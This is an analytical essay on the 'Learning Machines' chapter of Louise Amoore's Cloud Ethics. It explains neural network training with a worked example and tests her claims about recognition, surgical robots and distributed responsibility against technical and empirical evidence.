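# Louise Amoore on how neural networks learn to recognize: the "Learning Machines" chapter of Cloud Ethics

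## The book, its author and what a learning machine is

Machine learning programs learn their behavior from examples, while older programs follow rules written by a programmer. "The Learning Machines: Neural Networks and Regimes of Recognition" is the second chapter of Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020), a book on the ethics and politics of algorithms. The chapter is about neural networks, the learning programs behind most face and image recognition. Amoore claims that these networks not only detect what is already there but also help determine what anyone can recognize. She calls the joint human and machine arrangement that does this a regime of recognition.

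Amoore is Professor of Political Geography at Durham University and works on borders, security and data. She trained in political science, international studies and modern languages, as she explained in UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, an online conversation with the law professor Fleur Johns about a year and a half after the book came out. For the book she interviewed surgeons who operate with robots, and she watched computer scientists adjust a model for a borders and immigration team. She therefore writes about neural networks as an outsider to engineering. The geographer Till Straube, a contributor to Dwyer and O'Grady's *Cloud Ethics*, a 2021 review forum that shares the book's title, observes that her technical descriptions rely on verbatim quotation and move quickly to whatever helps the argument. Amoore replied in the same forum that engineers have no special insight here, since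 ideas like clustering, inference and classification belong just as much to the social sciences. That seems right about the ideas but less right about the arithmetic, which several of her claims depend on.

Amoore defines an algorithm as an arrangement of propositions. She means that its parts together produce a claim about the world ("this face is a match", "this applicant is a risk") that could have come out otherwise. She thinks the common description of an algorithm as a recipe, a list of steps to follow in order, is misleading. Her example to UNSW Centre for Ideas was a police force running face recognition on a crowd of protesters. The system returns a number, say 0.67. People have to debate the threshold, the score above which someone becomes a person of interest, before that number can mean anything. They also have to choose the data, which may include social media feeds as well as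 faces. A different choice of threshold or data could single out a different protester. Guha's *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'* quotes the book as locating the character of machine learning in "the relations among functions" more than in any series of steps.

The book's thesis follows from this. If an algorithm's behavior lies in how its parts relate, nobody can make it ethical by deleting a bad step or adding a good rule to the source code. The arrangement already contains value judgments and power relations, which Amoore calls ethicopolitics. Opening up the program won't settle who is responsible for what it does either, because in her view neither humans nor algorithms can ever give a complete account of their actions, and ethics has to start from that incompleteness.

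This argument is strong against the hope that reading the source code will expose the harm. It is weaker against rules in general, because a law that forbids a use or a regulator who moves a threshold also changes the arrangement. Amoore partly accepts this. When Helsinki and Amsterdam set up public registers of the algorithms they use, she called such steps important but insufficient, a milder position than the thesis suggests.

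Chapter 2 closes the first of the book's three parts. Chapter 1 compares cloud computing with the cloud chamber, the apparatus in which physicists first made the tracks of subatomic particles visible, and chapter 3 is about who writes an algorithm. In chapter 2, Amoore is mainly concerned with a machine learning that, in a line Guha quotes, "generates new limits and thresholds of what it means to be human", whereas public alarm is often about machines slipping out of human control. Erin McElroy, who reviewed the book for Society and Space, takes the chapter to be about the limits of the autonomous human subject, since people were never as separate from their machines as that alarm assumes. The surgeons and their robot are Amoore's main case.

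### The 1952 discussion

To explain what makes a machine a learning machine, Amoore goes back to a 1952 BBC radio program. In her retelling to UNSW Centre for Ideas, Alan Turing, a philosopher and a neurosurgeon debated what a machine would have to do to think. She says they all agreed that it would have to learn something beyond what a human had taught it.

The program is Newman, Turing and colleagues' *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 14 and 23 January of that year. The philosopher was Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon was Geoffrey Jefferson, and the fourth speaker was the mathematician Max Newman. Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the four men read from prepared remarks and that, by the BBC's estimate, about 100,000 people heard the first broadcast.

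Nobody in the transcript states the conclusion that Amoore reports, and the speakers end in disagreement, with Jefferson insisting that man is still "the one with the ideas". They come closest to agreeing when they discuss chess. Jefferson asks whether a machine can get better with practice, and Newman describes a routine for problems in which White must force mate in two moves. The machine picks a move at random and works through the consequences. If the move fails, it prints "wrong move" and stops. If the move succeeds, the machine changes its own instruction from "choose at random" to "try this move", so that it prints the solution at once on every later run. The man who wrote the routine need not have known the solution. Newman thinks this can fairly be called learning, and Jefferson supposes that it is.

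Turing hopes that once someone has taught a machine certain things, it will start doing other things on the teaching plan without any special teaching. Braithwaite doubts this. He says a machine cannot recognize similarities unless its program specifies which ones to expect, and that to learn from experience in general it would probably need something like appetites to direct its attention.

"Beyond what it had been taught" can mean an answer that the programmer did not have, which Newman's routine already produces, or an ability that arrives without teaching, which in 1952 was only Turing's expectation. Amoore's wording is closest to Turing's solo talk of May 1951, in which he compared a surprising machine to a pupil who "does something which he had not been explicitly taught to do". She may have run the two broadcasts together, or she may be summarizing generously. Her definition is still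 usable, but it rests on Turing's authority and not on a consensus between mathematics, philosophy and neuroscience.

Another exchange from the program suits her purposes better. Turing says that he has tried to teach a machine a simple operation and had to intervene a great deal. He was probably thinking of a 1948 design, described by Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), for a machine with one input for reward and another for punishment. Jefferson asks, "But who was learning, you or the machine?" Turing answers, "Well, I suppose we both were." In much of the chapter, Amoore tries to take that answer literally.

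### Machines that judge from examples

Engineers took up learning from examples for a more practical purpose, to build machines that could read print. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2020) traces today's methods to the pattern-recognition research of the 1950s and 1960s, especially two papers that Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of the Lincoln Laboratory gave in 1955. Selfridge and Dinneen set out to make a machine tell a printed A from a printed O. They chose letters because straight lines seemed too simple a task and faces too complicated. Letters vary in size, position, angle and font, and the machine had to handle As that neither it nor its builders had seen before.

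Selfridge and Dinneen searched by trial and error for sequences of operations on the image whose results differed between pictures labeled A and pictures labeled O, rather than trying to define an ideal A. Such a result is a feature, a pattern in the data that helps tell inputs apart. An A was then whatever the features grouped with the other As, even if all those images had no single thing in common. The category therefore depended heavily on which examples the builders happened to use. Selfridge saw this as a virtue rather than a flaw, because he thought the same was true of people: "experience alone affects the kind of thing we regard as significant".

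Toward the end of the decade researchers borrowed the loss function, a formula that measures how bad an answer is, from statistical decision theory. Laboratories had been building character readers with different methods, devices and data, and had no good way to compare them. The loss function gave them a common criterion, and it also let a machine measure and improve its own performance. By the mid-1960s the field had two standard ways of setting up a problem: supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Mendon-Plasek also writes that some of these researchers had a larger ambition. They reasoned that if machines could sort letters, tanks or fingerprints as people did, they could make social judgments as well. The border and policing systems that Amoore studies grew out of that reasoning.

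This history gives her "beyond" firmer support than the BBC transcript does. In a later article, *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) finds that early researchers often justified machine learning by its apparent capacity for "originality". But some participants in the 1955 session were skeptical. Its chair, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, warned that such programs could be said to think only as far as their designers had already examined the situations that might arise.

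### One neuron, one training step

A neural network applies supervised learning to a large number of small adjustable parts, called neurons. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which sets how strongly that number counts, and adds up the results. It then adds a constant, called the bias term, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result on. Amoore uses the word "bias" both in this technical sense and to mean unfair treatment of a group.

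Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Amoore accurately told the UNSW Centre for Ideas that the network breaks a complex task into sub-functions, that each layer handles some of them, and that "deep" refers to the additional layers. The last layer produces a score. Developers choose what counts as input and output, how many layers lie in between and where to set the threshold, while training determines the weights. Coyne (2021), in *Ethics and feature detection*, stresses this division of labor, noting that the process is not entirely automated.

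A single neuron is enough to show how. Suppose it has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.4 and −0.2 and a bias term of 0.1. The sum is

0.4 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

The fixed function is often the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives a score of about 0.60.

If the label on this example is 1, for "match", the score should have been higher. Cross-entropy loss, a standard loss function, measures the shortfall. When the target is 1, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score, or about 0.51 here. Training then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. For a sigmoid with cross-entropy, the gradient for each weight is the error (the score minus the target, 0.60 − 1 = −0.40) times the input that the weight multiplies. This gives −0.40 for the first weight and −0.20 for the second. The bias term behaves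 like a weight on a constant input of 1, so its gradient is −0.40. The update multiplies each gradient by a step size called the learning rate, which is 1 in this example, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight or bias.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First weight | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Second weight | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Bias term | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Score | 0.60 | 0.79 |
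| Loss | 0.51 | 0.24 |

The same input now scores 0.79. The second weight's role has changed most. Its input used to count against a match, and after one example it counts for almost nothing. No engineer set the new value, because learned values depend on the data. But an engineer did choose the rules for learning, which stay fixed (the update rule, the loss and the learning rate), and somebody supplied the label, so "beyond the rules" is a little strong.

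In a network with several layers, backpropagation carries the error at the output back to the earlier weights. It applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting from the output. If an earlier sigmoid neuron with output h feeds the final neuron through a weight v, the earlier neuron's error is the final error times v times h(1 − h), and its weights then update as above. Real training repeats this over very many examples, usually with a learning rate far below 1, so that no single example changes the weights as much as it does here.

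If the threshold for a match is 0.70, the example has moved from below it to above it, as intended. But the new weights also raise the score of a second case, with inputs 0.5 and 1, that played no part in the training. Its score goes from 0.52 to 0.71, so it is now a match too, because the neuron's weights were adjusted using another person's data.

Amoore has this effect in mind when she writes about "the attributes of ourselves and others". She told UNSW Centre for Ideas that she had objected to face recognition at a supermarket till. The store was deleting her face data, but she argued to the manager that this made no difference, since it would already have used her face to adjust the match scores for other people. In the toy neuron, one person's data can change another person's result, as she says. Whether this happens at a given till depends on how the operator runs the system. She describes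 these algorithms as learning from every engagement with the public, but engineers often freeze a network's weights before deploying it. In that case, one shopper's face doesn't affect the next shopper's score until someone retrains the network on it, although the operator can still use the faces it collects to set the threshold.

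## How a network comes to recognize, and what a regime of recognition is

The neuron in the worked example had two inputs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 150,528, one for each red, green and blue value of every pixel in a 224-by-224 photograph. McElroy lists it among the cases in Amoore's book. It is probably the easiest of them to analyze, because its makers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, reported nearly all their choices in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

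### AlexNet, layer by layer

AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. For a new photograph it returns 1,000 probabilities, one per label.

Giving every neuron its own weight for every pixel would take far too many weights, so AlexNet's first layer uses 96 filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, 11 pixels by 11, that slides across the picture four pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by its weights and adds the results, as the single neuron did. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 20, 20, 20, 200 and 200, and a small filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. The filter gives 0 over the first three pixels and 180 one pixel further along, where the brightness jumps, so it works as an edge detector.

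AlexNet's weights started as small random numbers, and nobody programmed it to detect edges. After training, most of its first-layer filters responded to edges and stripes at particular angles, or to patches of color. Four more convolutional layers combine these responses, and three ordinary layers turn the result into the 1,000 probabilities. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, quotes a standard description of such networks by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, in which early layers detect edges, the next ones detect motifs made of edges, and later ones detect parts of familiar objects. She contrasts this with social science, where a researcher chooses variables such as class or gender before looking at the data, whereas a network derives its features from the data during training.

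In the 2012 ImageNet contest, an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. An average of seven AlexNet-style networks had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had 26.2%. By 2015 the winning entry's error rate was 3.6%, below the 5.1% of one practiced human, and the contest ended in 2017. AlexNet is now obsolete, but its successors still learn their features during training.

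### The five moments

In a passage from page 71 that Coyne quotes, Amoore names five moments when "humans and algorithms generate a regime of recognition". All five have some counterpart in AlexNet.

| Moment | What the people involved settled | What training settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting training data | The 1,000 labels; which photographs fit them (paid online workers decided); that a mirror image shows the same thing | Nothing |
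| Detecting edges | The number and size of the filters | Which edges, stripes and colors they respond to |
| Deciding on hidden layers | Their number, order and connections | How the layers divide up the work |
| Assigning weights | The random start, the update rule, and a learning rate that the team lowered by hand | About 60 million values |
| Setting thresholds | That five guesses per picture count | Which labels score highest |

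The choice of labels mainly determined what AlexNet could recognize. The list had about 120 breeds of dog and three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. AlexNet could tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but it had no label for a nurse or a protester. Because its probabilities for the 1,000 labels had to add up to one, it gave photographs of nurses and protesters other labels from the list.

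The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so the team split it over two, which exchanged results only at certain layers. On every training run, the filters in the first hidden layer came out mostly indifferent to color on one card and mostly specific to color on the other. Nobody had planned this. It is a good example of a result that humans and algorithms produce together. It also slightly corrects Amoore, who in the same passage attributes the recognition of edges to "the exposure to data", because the connections between the cards mattered too.

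Of the features a network learns, edges seem the least political. Jason Yosinski, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2014) observed in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on natural images learn much the same edge and color filters in their first layer, whatever the dataset or task. A network for dog breeds and one for visa photographs would probably have similar first layers, but they would differ in their later layers and their labels.

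AlexNet has no threshold for a match. The nearest thing to one is the contest's rule allowing five guesses per picture. With the same weights, a single AlexNet was wrong on 18.2% of the validation pictures when allowed five guesses and on 40.7% when allowed one.

In the list on page 71, Amoore's term "probability weightings" is inexact, because AlexNet's weights are positive or negative numbers of any size, and only its final scores are probabilities. This slip doesn't harm her argument, but a later one about nationality does.

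### What it means to generate recognizability

In the 2021 review forum, Dwyer quotes Amoore's central claim, from page 69, that these networks "actively generate recognizability". Recognizability means being the kind of thing a system can pick out. There was no fact about whether AlexNet could recognize a Norfolk terrier until it was trained.

Amoore connects this to the French philosopher Henri Bergson. To perceive something, she told UNSW Centre for Ideas, "we have to extract it from the environment". In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Bergson treats perception as subtraction, in which a living thing drops whatever has no bearing on what it might do and perceives what remains. AlexNet also subtracts a great deal, since it trims every photograph to a square and each layer throws away detail that doesn't help to separate the labels. But you can only extract what is already there, so Bergson's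 account fits "generate" less well than Amoore implies. The two are compatible if the network generates a way of picking out terriers rather than the terriers themselves.

The claim has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that design choices limit what a system can register. Supporting it requires changing one choice, holding the rest fixed and looking for a difference in what the network picks up. Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues (2019) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When a standard network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 22% of the time. They then retrained the same design on ImageNet pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, and the figure rose to 81%. For people,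 it was 96%. The weak reading is true, and not trivially so, since nobody had set out to make the original network rely on texture.

The strong reading is that the system also changes what people can perceive and what they can claim. Catherine Jeffery adopts this reading in a 2021 review of the book for the International Journal of Communication. According to Jeffery, algorithms set the framework in which people make decisions, and the granting of rights comes to depend on algorithmic recognition. Experiments on networks cannot establish this claim, because it is about people and institutions.

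Amoore says, from her fieldwork, that radiologists who use image recognition have a changed sense of how they would spot an anomaly. Interviews can show that people feel this change, but showing that they see differently requires a measurement before and after. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) came close to one in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before the centers introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, using the detector made doctors worse at seeing growths without it.

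The claim about rights is easier to illustrate. In 2023 asylum seekers at the Mexican border had to request appointments with US officials through a phone app, CBP One, which required a live photograph of the applicant's face. Advocates told The Guardian that the app often failed to register dark-skinned applicants (*Facial recognition bias frustrates Black asylum applicants to US, advocates say*, 2023). People whose faces the software could not find had trouble even starting a claim. This is the strong reading at its most literal, though it depended on a government requiring people to use the app.

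### Dex-Net and the question of stakes

Amoore's other technical example, on page 77, is the Dexterity Network (Dex-Net), a harmless-looking system from the University of California, Berkeley that teaches robots to pick things up. In the abstract of her talk *The Attentiveness of Machines*, Amoore describes the network as learning an object's form from an archive of point clouds, which are sets of measured points on an object's surface. The robot then has to find a workable grip, even in clutter.

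Jeffrey Mahler, Jacky Liang and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known version in *Dex-Net 2.0*. They generated 6.7 million synthetic point clouds, each paired with a possible grip and a physics-based score for how well that grip would hold. The network learned to estimate from a depth image whether a given grip would succeed, and the robot tries the most promising one. The network never labels the object, so a mug and a shoe differ only in where a gripper can hold them. Bergson's account of perception fits very well here, because the robot perceives only what it can act on.

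Amoore concludes from this that "there are no low stakes experiments of machine learning", as she put it in a talk for UNSW Centre for Ideas. She treats the robot's grasp, the shape of an organ in surgery and a civilian body in drone footage there as a single problem of attention. Google employees who protested against their company's military image-recognition work distinguished war from commerce. In the review forum, Amoore replies that this distinction exempts Dex-Net from objection, although Google and the US Department of Defense both funded it.

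She is right that recognition techniques travel, and her own later work has a better example than Dex-Net. *A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) describes a military sales video by the software company Palantir in which a vehicle detector trained on ImageNet, the dataset with the 120 dog breeds, raises the alert. But Dex-Net's weights encode what a two-fingered gripper can hold and would be useless for finding civilians. Only method and skill carry over, as in most engineering.

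Amoore's evidence of direct harm is also poor. She told UNSW Centre for Ideas that a robot in a Volkswagen factory killed a worker because it mistook the person for a car door. At the time, Volkswagen attributed the 2015 death to human error while a team was setting up the robot, not to failed recognition. "No low stakes" is a useful reminder to ask where a technique may be used next, but taken literally, it would leave a regulator unable to rank a bottle-picking robot as lower risk than a drone.

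### When the user supplies the label

AlexNet's list of labels is the clearest case of a limit fixed in advance, but newer vision models have no such list. *SAM 3* (2025), by Nicolas Carion, Laura Gustafson and colleagues, describes a Meta model of the same name that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines everything in the picture that matches. If users can ask for whatever they like, it is less obvious that a regime of recognition has already determined what they can find.

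Most of the five moments remain after the change. The team trained SAM 3 on 4 million distinct phrases, and people and other AI models checked the matches. The team deliberately included phrases that sound plausible for a picture but don't apply to it. A separate part of the network estimates whether the named thing is in the picture at all. In the main test, the team also applies a threshold, counting only detections with a confidence above 0.5. They report that without further training the model does badly on specialist terms, such as types of aircraft or medical vocabulary.

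So the limits are much wider but also harder to see. Anyone could read AlexNet's list and notice that nurses were missing. With SAM 3 you have to try a phrase, and an empty result may mean either that the picture contains no such thing or that the model can't recognize what the phrase describes.

This damages the part of Amoore's argument about categories that somebody has fixed beforehand, but it offers little reassurance about surveillance. Her book opens with the 2015 protests in Baltimore, where a network extracted the words on placards from people's social media pictures. With an open-vocabulary model, an officer could type "placard" and search a crowd for a category nobody had prepared.

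### Looking at the features

Amoore's account also depends on features being hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network has learned, test whether they are. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands. They can then look at the pictures that activate each feature most strongly.

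In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Samuel Stevens, Wei-Lun Chao and colleagues used the tool to compare CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. CLIP had a feature for Brazil, which responded to the flag and to scenes of Rio de Janeiro, and they found nothing comparable in DINOv2. They could also change the output by suppressing or strengthening single features.

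This is very strong evidence for the weak reading, because whether a network has a feature for a country depends on how somebody chose to train it. It fits less well with Amoore's emphasis on opacity, since people can evidently find, name and alter some features.

However, Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2025) report in *Archetypal SAE* that sparse autoencoders trained on similar data can produce sharply different sets of features, and they propose a more stable design. Until such methods become more stable, a list of a network's features partly reflects the autoencoder that produced it. Amoore's term for an incomplete explanation, "partial account", fits such a list fairly well, though a partial account can still be good enough to catch a particular fault.

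### From a statistical norm to a social one

Dwyer, who has studied malware detection, finds Amoore most persuasive on norms and anomalies, but sees a step missing from her account. A network can establish that something is rare in its data, and Dwyer asks how it then becomes "abnormal", in the sense of suspect or wrong. Dwyer also wonders whether some forms of algorithmic recognizability do more damage than others.

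In the forum, Amoore mostly turns the question around and asks how anyone can tell good from bad when algorithms are producing new thresholds for both. She comes nearer to an answer in a footnote to her 2022 article, where she writes that machine learning may group voters by their features, but "a political attributive logic" defines how the group is supposed to behave. Her example is the 2016 US election, in which Cambridge Analytica's models clustered voters and Black voters received "deterrence" messages meant to keep them at home. The clustering grouped people who resembled one another in the data, and the campaign decided to discourage them from voting.

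That seems the right place to look, and it gives institutions a larger role than the phrase "generate recognizability" suggests. Yet in the same article Amoore declines to claim that ideas from computer science cause changes in how states govern, and calls the relation correlative, a "resonance". Her position is careful, but a resonance is not enough to support the strong reading, on which these systems change what people can perceive and claim.

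### Generative models

By 2024 Amoore was writing about systems that produce text and images. In an article, Amoore and colleagues contrast these systems with classifiers like AlexNet. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given a picture. A generative model estimates how its training data as a whole are distributed and draws new examples from that estimate, as when a language model picks a likely next word. Much criticism of AI has been about bad labels, and Amoore and colleagues ask what happens to that criticism when the categories seem to come from the data itself.

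Her view that a model narrows what people can decide is unchanged. In the Palantir demonstration, an operator asks a language model for three courses of action, and it generates an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team as options. Amoore and colleagues ask what the model would have had to learn to suggest de-escalation. It's a fair question, but the operator had asked for ways "to target this enemy equipment", which already excluded de-escalation.

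The article locates features in latent space, the compressed representation in which a model stores what it has learned, instead of in edges and layers. The model can generate a face that falls between the faces it trained on, and nobody can trace that face to a particular photograph. Amoore and colleagues infer that deleting a sensitive input, such as nationality in an asylum system, won't stop a model from reconstructing it.

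The conclusion is plausible, but their illustration doesn't support it. When a prompt gives Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and leaves Marie Curie's nationality to be filled in, GPT-3 continues with "Polish". They take this to show that the model learned nationality from the examples in the prompt. But the examples only established that the task was to give nationalities. The model had almost certainly learned during training that Curie was Polish. Offert and Phan give a more relevant case in *A sign that spells*. They find that the image generator DALL·E kept reproducing whiteness as a latent feature despite OpenAI's attempts to debias it.

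The article also overstates the contrast with labeled data. Companies usually fine-tune their language models on answers that people have written or ranked, which is a form of human labeling applied to whole replies at a later stage.

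## Surgeon and robot: who acts and who is responsible

For the chapter's main case, Amoore interviewed cancer surgeons at what McElroy describes as an oncology hospital in the UK. They used the da Vinci, a robot made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. The robot's thin arms enter the patient through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console near the operating table, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the body and moves two hand controls. The arms reproduce those movements on a smaller scale.

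The surgeons said "we" when they talked about operating. Amoore told the UNSW Centre for Ideas that she asked whether they meant the surgical team, and they said they meant the team and the robot. They also felt that their own bodies had changed, because the turn of the robot's wrist let them reach into the patient in ways they couldn't before. In the 2021 review forum, Dwyer quotes Amoore's question on page 62 about what it now means "to touch or feel an organ".

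People also say "we" about cars and boats, so the pronoun is weak evidence. Straube, who locates this discussion on pages 56 to 58, thinks such language usefully makes readers empathize with the algorithm, but finds Amoore vague about what sort of body an algorithm could have. The reports about reach are better evidence because they concern something the surgeons could do only with the machine.

Amoore builds an argument about responsibility on this case. It has four steps:

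1. Surgeon and robot form their skill together, so what acts in the operation is a composite of the two.
2. The system carries traces of many earlier operations by other people.
3. The phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises or approves what an automated system does, assumes one bounded person in control.
4. So responsibility has no single location, and ethics has to address the composite.

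In the abstract of her talk *On Intuition*, Amoore applies this to the courts. She writes that legal cases over robots and drones keep focusing on finding a particular surgeon or pilot to blame, while the errors of a neural network call for "an expanded and distributed sense of ethics".

### What the da Vinci had learned

When *Cloud Ethics* came out, the da Vinci surgical robots used in hospitals were remote-controlled machines. Their software scaled down the surgeon's movements and filtered out tremor, following rules that engineers had written. The surgeon chose where to cut, and the software did not improve with use.

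Machine learning was used with the robot, mostly in research. Intuitive had for years offered researchers an interface that streamed the instruments' movements. In 2014 the company and Johns Hopkins University released recordings of eight surgeons stitching, tying knots and passing needles on practice models, and researchers used the recordings to train programs to recognize gestures and grade skill. Amoore's phrase on page 59, "the data residue of multiple past humans and machine movements", fits these recordings well. But the recordings did not steer the instruments during operations on patients, so the second step of her argument was true of the research and mostly false of the operations her surgeons described.

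Amoore's claim about shared skill has better support. Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019), in *Sensing (Co)operations*, studied da Vinci teams in two teaching hospitals to see how the robot changed what people in the room could see and feel. Surgeons at the console had almost no sense of force, so they learned to judge it by eye, and the rest of the team adjusted its work as well. This supports her view that the skill belongs to an arrangement rather than to one person. It also suggests that the composite includes nurses and bedside assistants as well as a surgeon and a machine. Only the people adapted, because the robot didn't learn.

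Intuitive announced in September 2026 that its da Vinci 5 had European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the controls, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). As Amoore says, what a surgeon can feel depends on how somebody has built the system, but here the feeling comes from a force sensor and need not involve a neural network.

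### A robot that learned from other people's movements

Five years after Amoore's book, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) described in *SRT-H* the kind of robot her argument requires. The system, developed at Johns Hopkins, carried out part of a gallbladder removal without human help. It has two learned parts. The first takes in the camera images and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second turns that instruction and the images into movements.

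The public training dataset, *ImitateCholec*, contains over 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours, from 34 operations on pig gallbladders outside the body. The team divided the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks and recorded them with a research version of the da Vinci. The data collectors also deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as after a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover, because small errors add up over a long procedure. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time.

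Kim and colleagues then tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it succeeded on all eight. The *SRT-H* project page shows one run in which the clip applier reached for both tubes and the language part redirected it to one. Electronics360's headline, *Robot performs first fully autonomous gallbladder surgery without human assistance* (2025), overstates the result, since the experiment covered one phase of the operation and used no living animal. The robot was also slower than a surgeon, and eight successes out of eight are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

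Surgical robots in hospitals are still less autonomous than those in laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, classifies most commercial systems as Level 0, meaning they have no autonomy. Even the humanoid robot that removed a pig's gallbladder in 2026 was a remote-controlled tool, as Huang (2026) reports in *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery*.

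"Data residue" literally describes SRT-H, because past human movements shape how its instruments move. This residue is unusually easy to trace, even though Amoore tends to treat the presence of many past people in a system as a reason why nobody can locate responsibility. Anyone can look up how many operations went into it, which tasks they covered and which mistakes the collectors staged.

### Fixed weights and updating weights

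Tracing a harm to a decision also depends on whether a system's weights stay fixed once it is in use. Jeffery, like Amoore, describes algorithms as adjusting their weights while they act, but medical software has mostly kept them fixed. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration noted that the learning systems it had authorized were typically "locked" before sale. Its December 2024 guidance lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned updates and the tests each update must pass.

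A locked release is an identifiable decision because somebody approved one set of weights on one date. An investigator can later run the same input through those weights and check the output. Continuous updating makes this harder. In the toy neuron, a single update produced a match for someone who had played no part in the training. If the operator had kept only the newest weights, nobody could prove afterward what score that person had received before the update.

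But people also decided to let the weights change, and decided whether to keep the old ones. The SRT-H team would like the robot to keep learning from surgeons' interventions. If a hospital allowed that, a spoken correction during one operation could change how the robot operates on the next patient. Amoore's description of surgeon and robot learning together would then be accurate, and the hospital would need a log of every version to find out what went wrong.

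### The human in the loop

Amoore objects to the phrase "human in the loop" for two reasons. First, "the human" has usually meant a small and privileged part of humanity, a point she takes from the feminist historian of science Donna Haraway. Second, automated systems involve people at every level. Her example is a British police force that uses an algorithm to help decide whether to hold someone in custody. The score the officer sees depends on tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier decisions about other people, so it is unclear which human the phrase refers to.

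This argument works well against the slogan but less well against more careful versions of the idea, which don't assume a lone controller. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) points out that staff would still choose a more autonomous robot's task and path, configure it, position the patient and keep them stable. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the training and authority to override it, and to know that people tend to trust machines too much. These are separate jobs, and a different person can fail at each.

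A stronger criticism than either of Amoore's is that the person in the loop may be unable to do what the role demands. Nordqvist notes that the routine steps most suitable for automation are also the ones on which trainee surgeons practice. A surgeon who has rarely placed a clip by hand would be poorly prepared to step in when the robot misplaces one. The Polish colonoscopy results, if they reflect a real loss of skill, are an early sign of this problem.

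In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system that they only partly control. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the main cause. But it also found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it criticized the company's safety management and the state's oversight.

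The prosecution is a good example of the habit Amoore describes in *On Intuition*. But the board's report is a problem for her conclusion, because the board dealt with a composite of driver, software, company and state and still specified what each human party had done wrong.

### Causes, blame and liability

Amoore's evidence about shared skill and data residue concerns causes, so her conclusion about responsibility requires an extra assumption.

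Suppose that a successor to SRT-H, supervised by a surgeon, clips the main bile duct instead of the small duct that leads from the gallbladder, a well-known and serious surgical error. Many people helped cause this, including everyone whose demonstrations shaped the weights, because without them the robot would have moved differently. To be morally responsible, a person must usually also have known of the danger, or been in a position to know, and have been able to do something about it. That could apply to an engineer who skipped a test, a manager who bought the robot without training the staff, or a surgeon who had stopped watching. Legal liability, by contrast, can fall on a company that did nothing blameworthy.

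A surgeon who has never used a robot also learned the skill from teachers and earlier patients, but that doesn't excuse leaving a swab inside someone. Shared skill therefore isn't enough to remove individual responsibility, and Amoore needs some other difference between surgery with and without a robot. The best candidate is that with a learning system, there may be nobody who knew or controlled enough to be at fault, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Such gaps may exist, but they have to be shown case by case, and whoever released a system they could not predict is an obvious person to question first.

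Coyne disputes the extra assumption with a more everyday example. If the average age in a community is 45 and officials use that figure to close schools or care homes, the responsibility lies with the officials and whoever gave them bad statistical advice. Nobody would say that the people who filled in the census share it. Coyne thinks responsibility in machine learning likewise lies with those who design, select, adjust and use the algorithm and those who choose its training data.

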